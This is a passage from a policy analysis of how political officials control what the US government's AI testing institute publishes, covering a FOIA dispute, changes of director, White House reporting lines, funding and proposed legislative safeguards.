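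In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed the request to four items: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October, saying it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part.

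The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had refused to release the information despite the September agreement. The refusal may not have broken the agreement, because agreeing on which records to look for did not commit the administration to releasing them.

ONCD sent a Vaughn index with its letter, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the index.

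| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Five weeks before it finished the framework, the government was already telling developers which partners could have early access. The draft order dates from three days after Trump cancelled the first signing, and it is the only record the government cited on the legal authority for either programme. The index lists no final legal opinion and no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

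### How the four exemptions work

FOIA has nine exemptions. An agency that relies on one must justify the exemption if the requester sues. The agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part, whether or not there is a lawsuit.

Exemption 1 protects records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. ONCD said in its letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". But a White House official, asked about the framework, told Axios on 3 August that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone", which is hard to reconcile with ONCD's claim. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the text may include the classified threshold. Or officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request arrives.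 Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but they can read a disputed document in private to check whether the claim is plausible and whether some passages could be released.

Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires or permits secrecy. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have accepted for this purpose. ONCD relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. A company's report of a software flaw would fit that description much better than rules the government wrote itself. Protect Democracy had argued that the public needed the records quickly, partly because Congress would soon decide whether to renew the same law.

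Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from outside. ONCD says the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists. This is probably a sound reason to withhold the names, since a developer's rivals would like to know who its customers are. It would not justify withholding the criteria officials used to choose among those customers, and ONCD did not claim the exemption for the framework.

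Exemption 5 protects internal documents that the government could also keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD invoked three kinds of protection under it:

- deliberative process, which covers drafts and advice that officials exchange before a decision, so that they can speak frankly
- attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential legal advice
- presidential communications, which covers the advice that a president and close advisers receive when making decisions

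The draft executive order is a typical Exemption 5 document, because officials wrote it before the decision and it includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The case for withholding the framework is weaker. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency cannot use the deliberative privilege to withhold a policy it has adopted, and the White House had said the framework was complete. The presidential privilege helps the government more because it can cover final documents as well as drafts. But officials reviewed the framework with at least half a dozen companies, which makes it harder to describe as confidential advice to the president.

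Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of 6 November 2026. The government had not released the framework by then.

### What FOIA can do for technical findings

The lawsuit produced an index that made public the framework's title, date and length, and how many messages the government had sent about trusted partners. Agencies rarely provide such a detailed list unless a requester sues. A judge can also overrule officials and order them to release a document, which neither a letter from a senator nor an appeal inside the Commerce Department can do.

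A complete victory in the case would give the public a set of rules but no test results. Protect Democracy did not send its requests to NIST, which would hold the 2024 red-teaming report and the institute's unpublished model evaluations. If someone requested those records, Exemption 1 should matter less for unclassified evaluations, but Exemption 4 would protect much of what an American developer supplied for a test. NIST could also invoke the five-year protection for some results produced jointly under a CRADA. An unpublished evaluation of a model that anyone can download would be easier to obtain, because no company had to supply anything in confidence.

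Exemption 5 would be the main obstacle to getting the red-teaming report. If nobody at NIST formally approved it, the agency could call it a draft. Courts generally protect facts less than opinions, so a requester would have a better chance of getting the number of successful attacks than the recommendations for improving NIST AI 600-1.

A requester also has to know roughly what to ask for. Few people outside NIST and the exercise could have asked for the red-teaming report before WIRED's sources revealed it. FOIA covers only existing records, so the institute does not have to write up a test or compile a list of its evaluations to answer a request. If officials cancel a project early, the only records may be notes and emails, many of which Exemption 5 would protect.

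FOIA requests are also slow. Protect Democracy waited 12 weeks for a full refusal, even with lawyers, a lawsuit and a request for urgent treatment. El-Mallawany says ordinary requests routinely take many months or longer. A model evaluation released after a year may describe a product its developer has already replaced. Groups on the right have had trouble too. America First Legal's *Complaint* (2026), filed in February, accuses the heads of ONCD and the White House budget office of failing to comply with FOIA.

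FOIA does not cover the White House Office, which includes the president's immediate advisers. Protect Democracy argues that ONCD and the science office are agencies under the law, and both have procedures for handling requests. Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* states that ONCD does not process requests for the White House Office, which is separate. Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly gave CAISI the June directive, runs ONCD, so anyone could request a written copy from his office or from Commerce, though either might claim Exemption 5. If he gave the directive only by telephone and nobody took notes, there is no record to request.

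## Appointments, dismissals and reporting lines

The people who run the institute influence what it publishes even if they never refuse to publish a report. A director can move staff to other work, leave a draft unread, or fail to send it to the head of NIST for approval, which leaves the author with no refusal to appeal. Anyone who can appoint or dismiss the director has some of the same influence. Three directors left between February 2025 and July 2026, one of them after four days in the job. That autumn the White House was reportedly preparing to manage the institute more directly.

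### The first director and the threatened cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure within three weeks of Trump's return to office in January 2025. Meyer does not suggest that anyone forced her out. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year to run the American National Standards Institute, a private body that coordinates voluntary standards. So neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head when news of the staff cuts broke.

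On 19 February, Axios and Bloomberg reported planned dismissals that would have removed up to 15% of NIST's staff. The institute was especially exposed because it was new and government employees are usually on probation for their first year. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Meyer that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI, but he was reacting to cuts that nobody had confirmed.

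It is unclear how many of the institute's staff the administration dismissed, but the institute did not collapse as predicted. By May 2026 it counted more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that their developers had not yet released, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2026 Transformer still listed Paul Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety and said that many people considered its technical staff among the best in Washington.

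Stella Biderman believed that NIST rewrote its consortium agreement that March partly to survive. If she was right, the threat may still have affected the institute's documents.

### Collin Burns's removal

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, lasted four days as director in April 2026. Accounts differ on who removed him and whether he had properly started. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, in which the department chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in after Burns had taken up the post.

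No official has given a fuller reason on the record. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* says Burns lost the job over his ties to the company. The explanation is plausible because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". But not every part of the government was hostile, since the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time.

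There was also a reasonable argument against appointing him: the director oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors, so a recent Anthropic employee would have had a conflict of interest. But agencies usually handle such conflicts by keeping the person out of particular decisions, and the institute had employed Christiano despite his past at OpenAI. The department did not cite a conflict when it explained its choice.

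Burns's removal could affect publications because the institute recruits from a few companies. A researcher who used to work at Anthropic might now hesitate to put their name on a report that makes an Anthropic model look good, or might soften one that makes a rival look bad. No current employee has said publicly that this has happened. It would be very hard to detect, because the caution would come before there was a draft to block.

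### Chris Fall and the acting director

Fall ran the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In April a Commerce spokesman called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without mentioning a time limit. When he resigned in July, an official said the appointment was "always intended to be temporary".

One detail supports this explanation, which sounds as if it was invented afterwards. A Commerce official told Axios on 20 July that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office only on 30 June, so the search must have begun about then, before Fall's resignation became public. In his August letter to Lutnick, Representative Khanna first wrote that Fall had resigned, but later cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both directors. The accounts by Axios and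 The Next Web support only the resignation.

Khanna also linked the turnover to the missing tests of Chinese propaganda and presented both as signs of an unstable institute, but he did not show that one caused the other. The publication dates do not correspond closely to the changes of director either. The institute released its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation about a week after Burns's removal, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 three days after the department confirmed that Fall was leaving.

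Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director of the institute while continuing to run NIST. In July the department expected to announce a permanent successor within weeks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that there was still no permanent successor.

Combining the posts affects publication because the head of NIST formally approves research reports. A separate director could press NIST's head to release a finding, and might resign or complain to Congress if that failed. While Raman holds both posts, there is no separate director to do this. The arrangement could also speed up publication, since Raman can approve a report without persuading anyone above him at NIST. But he also has an agency of thousands to run, so a draft can wait a long time without anyone intending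 to suppress it.

### White House management

On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the story. The three, whose names are not public, would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI.

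A senior Commerce official gave The Information a different account, saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute six months earlier. That would have been around April, the month Burns was removed. Both sources are anonymous, and each account favors its source's side, since the White House official's blames Commerce and the Commerce official's makes the department look cooperative.

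The invitation is somewhat hard to reconcile with the Washington Post's account of May, in which Commerce officials were fighting Cairncross's office over who should evaluate models. Lutnick may have offered to share control hoping to keep the institute in his department.

If Kratsios and Cairncross accepted the Commerce Secretary's invitation, then Cairncross, one of the officials who reportedly gave the June directive to pause publication, would have been acting as an invited manager rather than as an outsider giving orders to another department. Congress seems to have understood that its requests should go to these two officials. Senator Budd (2026) addressed his June letter to them and sent copies to Lutnick, three other senior members of the administration and the head of the National Security Agency, but not to anyone at NIST.

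The Associated Press added in November that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report "informally" to an unnamed White House office. It cited two former government officials who knew about the ongoing discussions and asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The request may be a looser form of the October plan or a separate arrangement. Neither story establishes that the three officials have moved.

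Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may also have a say in the institute's reports. In October Trump made him the administration's AI czar, responsible for coordinating federal work on the technology. According to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members report directly to the president and the chief of staff. The other members Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office. Clayton has no publicly known authority over the institute's reports, but he runs the office that Cairncross's staff had wanted to put in charge of evaluations.

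### Who would now approve a release

Formally, Raman or his designee still approves a research report. No published order or delegation gives Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton a role in that decision. If their approval is now necessary in practice, the requirement comes from an unpublished informal arrangement.

An informal arrangement would leave little record. If Kratsios told Raman he was uncomfortable with a report and Raman held it for a while, NIST's files would show a draft awaiting approval. If Kratsios had no objection, they would show an ordinary approval by the head of NIST. The author would not learn in either case that Raman had consulted the White House.

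If the three officials went to the White House on loan and remained Commerce employees, the department's rules on communications and scientific integrity would presumably still bind them. If they became White House staff, the rules would no longer apply to them but would still protect the researchers left at NIST, who could then have managers not subject to the same rules on suppressing science.

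### A budget that others can change

The institute also depends on political goodwill for its funding. Congress gave it $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Under the 2026 wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ, the institute may receive "up to $10,000,000", while NIST's AI research as a whole must receive "no less than" $55 million.

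IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, estimated what the institute would need to carry out the tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan. These estimates can be compared with the sums under discussion in Washington.

| Funding | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Congressional funding, 2026 | $10 million |
| The same, with half of a two-year government technology loan | $15 million |
| House bill, as of July 2026 | $20 million |
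| IFP's estimate for a minimal institute | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the Action Plan's tasks | $84 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of the need | Close to $100 million |

IFP estimated that one technical employee costs about $350,000 in total. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. The loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, so without new money the institute's budget would have fallen by a third on 1 October 2026. Britain's institute has more than three times the staff, according to Transformer.

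Political appointees can make up much of the shortfall without asking Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move about 70% of the agency's $1.1 billion main research account, or roughly $770 million. Doubling the institute's $10 million budget would take little more than 1% of that. Appointees can also leave the budget unchanged without explaining why, so the institute has reason to avoid reports that would annoy them.

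There is no public evidence that anyone has threatened the institute's funding because of a finding. The administration's request for 2027 would nearly triple the sum from Congress, which does not suggest an attempt to cut its funding. But in its budget slides, NIST (2026) lists analyzing advanced Chinese models and testing commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats as purposes of the money. An institute that wanted more money would have good reason to put those subjects first.

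### Influence or independence

Supporters of closer White House control told the Associated Press that it could make the institute more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. They have a point, because distance from the White House had not made the institute powerful. In June 2026 Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* profiled the officials shaping AI policy, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It mentioned Fall only as the person holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad. The following month, as NDTV noted, the White House listed the Commerce Department as a participant in its GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse but did not list the institute.

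Kratsios has also publicly supported more funding for the institute. He told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources", and that the government needed to recruit talented people for limited periods because private companies pay much better. If he manages the institute, he will be well placed to argue for its budget.

Cairncross may be a less useful patron. Axios reported that his dispute with Bessent was getting worse, that Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had reacted too slowly to the new models, and that Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave. An institute that reports to Cairncross could gain access to meetings but also be drawn into his disputes, including the one with Bessent's department, which helps lead the government's classified testing.

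Some critics told the Associated Press they worried that the White House might alter or mute the institute's findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy.

Nobody has shown that an official changed a score or a conclusion in a published report. The reported June directive concerned whether the institute could publish at all. That directive and the lack of reports on American models give more support to the fear that findings were suppressed than to the fear that they were altered, but neither proves that the White House suppressed a particular result.

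Deference to industry is only one of the risks. In 2026 the administration was in open conflict with Anthropic while the institute was testing Anthropic's models. If the officials in that conflict also manage the institute, Anthropic's customers may distrust a harsh report on its models, and its rivals may distrust a favourable one published after the conflict ends. The institute would then lose much of its influence, even if both reports were accurate.

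An agency under political leadership can still publish its findings. The Associated Press compared the institute with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and shares the results with the public. That agency also answers to a cabinet secretary. But car buyers are used to seeing its crash ratings and would notice if they stopped, whereas the institute has never had a regular schedule for publishing its evaluations.

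## Proposals to protect technical findings from political review

Congress could give the institute a publication schedule, a legal duty to release its findings, or a director whom officials cannot easily overrule. Members of both parties proposed AI testing bills in 2026, but the bills' publication requirements apply mainly to AI companies, leaving officials largely free to decide what the government releases. Other fields, especially economic statistics, have stronger protections, but no member of Congress appears to have proposed them for AI evaluations.

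### Bills that would write the institute into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act has made the most progress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would give the institute a legal basis for five years, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and require it to evaluate systems from the United States and foreign adversaries.

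The text prepared for the committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would not require the institute to publish those evaluations. Under a clause headed "Optional publication", the director "may" release an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate". The institute's publications would go through the NIST laboratories' internal review, but only where the director considers that practicable and appropriate.

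The bill would still change who has the legal power to publish, giving it to the director. An official who wanted to stop a report would have to persuade or replace the director. Replacement would be easy, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal.

Transformer argued that a statute would help insulate the institute from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The argument is convincing about keeping the office open but less so about publication. If the law makes publication optional, officials can cite it when asked why a report is missing.

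The bill could make results about American models harder to obtain. FOIA would not apply to information that a developer shares with the institute, and the institute could not publish it without the developer's consent. NIST can already withhold some joint results for up to five years under a CRADA, but the bill's protection would have no time limit. It is unclear whether a test score counts as information the developer shared, though a cautious lawyer would probably treat the score of an unreleased model that way. These restrictions would not affect reports on Chinese open-weight models, so the bill could entrench the current pattern of publishing reports on Chinese models but not American ones.

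The bill's one firm publication duty would give the institute 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems that matter for national or economic security. Under Trump's June 2026 order, by contrast, agencies set the threshold for a "covered" model through a classified process.

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from February 2026, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. It would let NIST's director release "aggregated, deidentified information" where appropriate, which would suit a report on industry trends but not one on a named product. Companies would decide which of their material is confidential, and only the company and the institute could see it. This would prevent White House officials from reading the material before publication, but it would also prevent security agencies that might need to act on it from seeing it.

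Two other proposals are similar. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lists duties that include "publishing" security tools and guidelines but only "conduct[ing]" evaluations. FedScoop reported that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the institute from 2027 to 2029. Transformer wrote that a provision overriding state AI laws had left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also establish the institute by law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in April, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

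Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had left House committees over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Making companies publish instead

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's detailed disclosure rules apply to developers.

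A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own published safety plan. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company would have to post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a government-licensed assessor to report at least every six months on whether the plan was good enough.

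The assessor would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so neither could ask for changes before the other saw it. Companies could redact trade secrets, security details and anything that endangers the public, but would have to describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it. If a federal or state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the department would have 30 days to review it.

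Penalties would reach $1 million per day for each violation. State attorneys general could also sue, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the administration. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violations would pause the state's case.

These rules would give the public much more information than it has now, but they would not make public anything the government found in its own tests. The government's copies of the licensed assessors' reports would be exempt from FOIA, so the public would depend on the developer's redacted version. A Commerce official appointed by the Secretary would license the assessors and could revoke their licences, which would give an administration some influence over people who report unwelcome results. OpenAI supports the proposal for outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

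Under the bill's emergency powers, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to give the factual basis in writing before making the order final. That would improve on the department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which cited an undisclosed concern. But the bill would require a technical assessment only if the Secretary had already published relevant test methods, which would give the department an incentive not to publish any.

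### The push for testing in September 2026

Several current and former AI company employees warned publicly in September that their own products could threaten humanity. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, responded by asking for a vote on their 2025 bill to create a federal programme to assess AI systems. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

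Their bill would put the programme in the Department of Energy, which has nuclear weapons laboratories and long experience of secret work. This would take evaluations away from a department whose job is to promote American business, but it would do less to protect findings from politics. The president can also dismiss the Energy Secretary, and the department may be even more inclined to classify results.

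Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were negotiating a separate safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that they might introduce it as early as the following week. Thune, the majority leader, was still working on an AI bill in early October.

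Republican leaders resisted the push. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its pre-election recess, and Trump called the warnings a hoax. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party could pass a bill alone.

On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan under which NIST would set safety standards and both the government and outside groups would test models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that developers would have to disclose risks and report safety incidents. The plan has no legislative text yet, but it could shape the committee's work if Cantwell returns as chair. She could then add a requirement that the government disclose its own test results, which the plan's rules for developers do not cover.

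### The Scientific Integrity Act

The Scientific Integrity Act would directly address the suppression of scientific findings, though it is not specific to AI. Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, has introduced it several times, most recently in early 2025. The House Science Committee approved a version in 2019 with votes from both parties, but no version has become law.

The bill would prohibit suppressing or altering scientific findings, or delaying their release without a scientific reason. It would apply to people who manage research, communicate it or use it in decisions, including most of the appointees who might want to block a report. A president could not suspend it by executive order, which is how Trump suspended the integrity policies that agencies adopted under Biden.

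NIST's policy already banned unreasonable delay when officials held back the 2024 red-teaming report, but the ban had no visible effect. The bill would leave much of the enforcement to agencies' internal procedures, which depend on someone being willing to complain.

### An independent clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes using private auditors under federal supervision. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, help fund them with voluntary fees from companies, and decide which auditor examines which developer. Developers currently test their own models or choose the outside testers, who have a reason to avoid offending a customer.

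Its authors, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, chose this design partly because they expect government agencies to become less independent. They cite two Supreme Court cases. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. If a president can control agencies that Congress designed to be independent, an institute inside the government may not stay independent for long.

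A president who controlled the clearinghouse's leadership could likewise influence which auditors it accredited, or assign difficult ones to unimportant jobs. The proposal's four main recommendations cover overseeing, accrediting, funding and assigning auditors. To protect findings, it would also need a rule that auditors publish their results without the clearinghouse's permission. And because the fees are voluntary, a developer who expected a bad report might not join.

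### How statistical agencies protect a release date

Economic statistics are often politically unwelcome, and the government has long had rules to prevent interference with them. A 1985 directive from the White House budget office requires agencies that produce major indicators, such as the unemployment rate, to announce release dates in advance. The president receives the figures shortly before the public does, but other officials may not comment until a set time after publication. These rules stop an administration from delaying a bad number until after an election or presenting its own interpretation first.

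Under a second directive, from 2008, the statistical agency writes and issues its own press release. Political officials in its department may review the draft only to check that it contains no policy statements. A similar rule would have required Lutnick's praise of American AI to appear in a separate statement from the DeepSeek results.

Because new models do not come out on a fixed schedule, the institute could tie its deadline to an event rather than a calendar date, for example by promising a report within 60 days after a major model goes on sale. If the deadline passed with no report, anyone could see that something was wrong, unlike with the June 2026 halt.

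The statistical rules protect the figures better than they protect the person in charge of them. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a weak jobs report on schedule, and Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The next month's report also came out on time. A future commissioner may still be more cautious about choices less visible than a release date, such as which surveys to expand.

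### Deadlines, written refusals and public lists

A deadline would help with reports that are withheld without a formal refusal. British government social researchers follow a protocol that calls for publication within 12 weeks of agreeing the final version. NIST could adopt a similar limit and require a named official to sign a written refusal for any report that misses it. The FRONTIER Act would set companies a 30-day deadline, but the AI bills do not appear to set one for the institute.

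Officials could evade the rule by never calling a report final. To prevent this, the period could begin when researchers submit the report for review, with an extension if reviewers find errors. A deadline could also encourage hurried work, so the rule would need to let reviewers pause it for technical reasons they state in writing.

A public list of finished but unreleased work would cost even less. In 2016, Congress set a similar requirement for federal inspectors general, telling them to describe in their half-yearly reports any audit they had closed without disclosing publicly. Medicine has a broader requirement under which sponsors of many clinical trials must register a trial near its start and report the results, usually within a year of collecting the main data. Compliance has been patchy, but outsiders can count the missing results and name the sponsors.

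Registering projects at the start would suit the institute better than listing them at the end, because it would also reveal projects that officials cancelled. An entry could give the subject, start date and current status. The institute could identify an unreleased model by a code until the developer announced it. Nobody appears to have proposed such a register for government AI tests.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

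Some findings should stay secret, at least for a time, and the usual solution is to write two versions of the report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, often gives officials the full report and later publishes a version without the sensitive parts.

For an AI evaluation, the public version could give the model's name, the kinds of ability tested, the overall scores and their uncertainty. The restricted version would contain the prompts, the working attacks and the software used to steer the model. For an unfixed flaw, the institute could set a date for full publication and give the developer until then to repair it, as security researchers commonly do.

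An official deciding what belongs in the secret part could use a real danger as an excuse to remove an embarrassing score. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to describe and justify each redaction would reduce that risk if Congress applied it to the government too. A security specialist outside the institute's chain of command could check the justifications without a say over the rest of the text.

Even a short summary can reveal too much. From a statement that one named model is far better than its rivals at biological design, a malicious user could learn which product to try. In that case, the institute could withhold the model's name until the developer had improved its safeguards, and still publish the finding that current safeguards can fail.

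### Partners, inspectors general and Congress

Outside partners could publish findings that officials prefer to hold back, if their contracts allowed it. Universities often agree to let a sponsor remove its confidential information from a paper before publication, and then publish whether or not the sponsor likes the conclusions. A similar term in NIST's agreements might give the agency 60 days to identify dangerous or confidential passages. NIST has instead become more restrictive with its consortium, whose members may publicly describe the consortium's work only in a fixed statement.

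Because this protection stops an agency from controlling publication, the agency may choose partners who are unlikely to cause trouble, or stop working with outsiders on sensitive subjects. Companies may also refuse to let a university group test a product if the group can publish without their consent.

Inspector general review would help when staff suspect a political motive and need someone who can demand emails. The Commerce Department could send its inspector general every complaint about a withheld finding, instead of only those about the Secretary's and Deputy Secretary's immediate staff. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act provides for inspector general reporting and audits, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), but one section's title suggests that the audits concern temporary research fellows. Inspectors general also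 work slowly and depend on the president to keep their jobs; Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

Congress could also ask to receive findings directly. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the IRS, sends annual reports to Congress, and the law bars the IRS, the Treasury and the White House budget office from reviewing them first. The AI Security and Innovation Act would also require an annual report on the institute, but the Commerce Secretary would write it, and it would not have to list the institute's completed evaluations.

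### What the British institute does differently

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes more about American models than its American counterpart does, but it is not independent of politicians. It is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer reported that the institute's interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency.

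This suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders or intelligence agencies and still publish. The British government presents the institute's research as a reason for other countries to listen to Britain, so ministers benefit when the institute publishes. Britain also has fewer frontier AI companies to protect, so a bad result for an American model is less awkward for the British government than for the American one.

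The British practice may be fragile for the same reason. It depends on what ministers want and what developers permit. No statute obliges the institute to release an evaluation, so Britain has no legal protection for Congress to copy. Britain also chooses what to publish, and readers cannot tell from its reports how many tests it has kept private.

### Applying the safeguards to four cases

The table shows the estimated effect each safeguard would have had if it had been in force at the time and officials had obeyed it. "In part" means the public would have learned something useful, but the decision would still have stood.

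| Safeguard | Unpublished 2024 report | 2025 CRADA revision | 2026 publication halt | 2026 change in reporting lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | No | No | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | No | In part | Probably not | Perhaps |
| Scientific Integrity Act | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No | No | In part | No |
| Independent clearinghouse | No | No | In part | No |
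| Fixed release schedule | Perhaps | No | Probably | No |
| Deadline and written refusal | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Public register of studies | In part | No | In part | No |
| Public and secret versions | Probably not | No | Perhaps | No |
| Partners' right to publish | Probably | In part | In part | No |
| Inspector general review | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No |

For the 2024 report, a partner's right to publish would probably have worked best, because outsiders had run the exercise and helped to write the report. A deadline would also have helped. If the authors had finished in early January 2025, a 12-week limit would have required Trump's appointees to release the report or sign a refusal by around the start of April. The bills on the institute would have made no difference, because the exercise grew out of a programme run by another part of NIST.

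Most of the safeguards would not have affected the CRADA revision, since nobody withheld a finding. Publication rules cannot protect research that an agency decides not to pursue. Congress can protect a subject only by naming it in law. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act names labels and provenance records for synthetic content, which NIST had deleted from the agreement. The bill's list of functions does not include fairness, so that subject would remain at the administration's discretion. The House Science Committee also approved a bill in June that would direct NIST to support research on the origin of digital content.

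A signed refusal would have helped most in the 2026 halt, because there may be no written copy of the reported directive. If officials had needed to refuse each evaluation separately and give a reason, they might have released the harmless ones to save trouble. They could also have cited national security every time, but the identical refusals would still have shown Congress that there was a general halt.

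Laws can do little about informal reporting lines. The AI Security and Innovation Act would place the institute inside NIST and have its director appointed through the agency's head, which would make it hard to justify openly moving the institute to the White House. But the Act would not stop a White House official from calling the director, and it would require the White House to include the director in its meetings on AI policy, which could bring the director and the White House even closer.

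### Should elected officials control what agencies publish?

Government scientists, unlike the president, do not answer to voters. They can be wrong, and their politics can influence what they choose to measure. A government report that one company's model is unsafe could drive away that company's customers, so there is a case for having an accountable official approve it. Courts may also reject the strictest bans on interference because they put part of the executive branch beyond the president's control.

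This is a good argument for letting elected officials choose research priorities and decide what to do about the results, but a weaker one for letting them conceal a result, because voters cannot hold a president accountable for a decision they know nothing about. An administration that disagrees with an evaluation can publish a reply. The Government Accountability Office routinely prints an agency's objections alongside its findings, so readers can judge both.

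Deadlines, registers and written refusals fit this division better than a complete ban on political review. A Commerce Secretary could still block an evaluation, but would have to do so under their own name and give a reason that Congress and the public could question. These rules would barely burden a confident administration, since it would rarely need to refuse. But an administration willing to accept the criticism could keep refusing.
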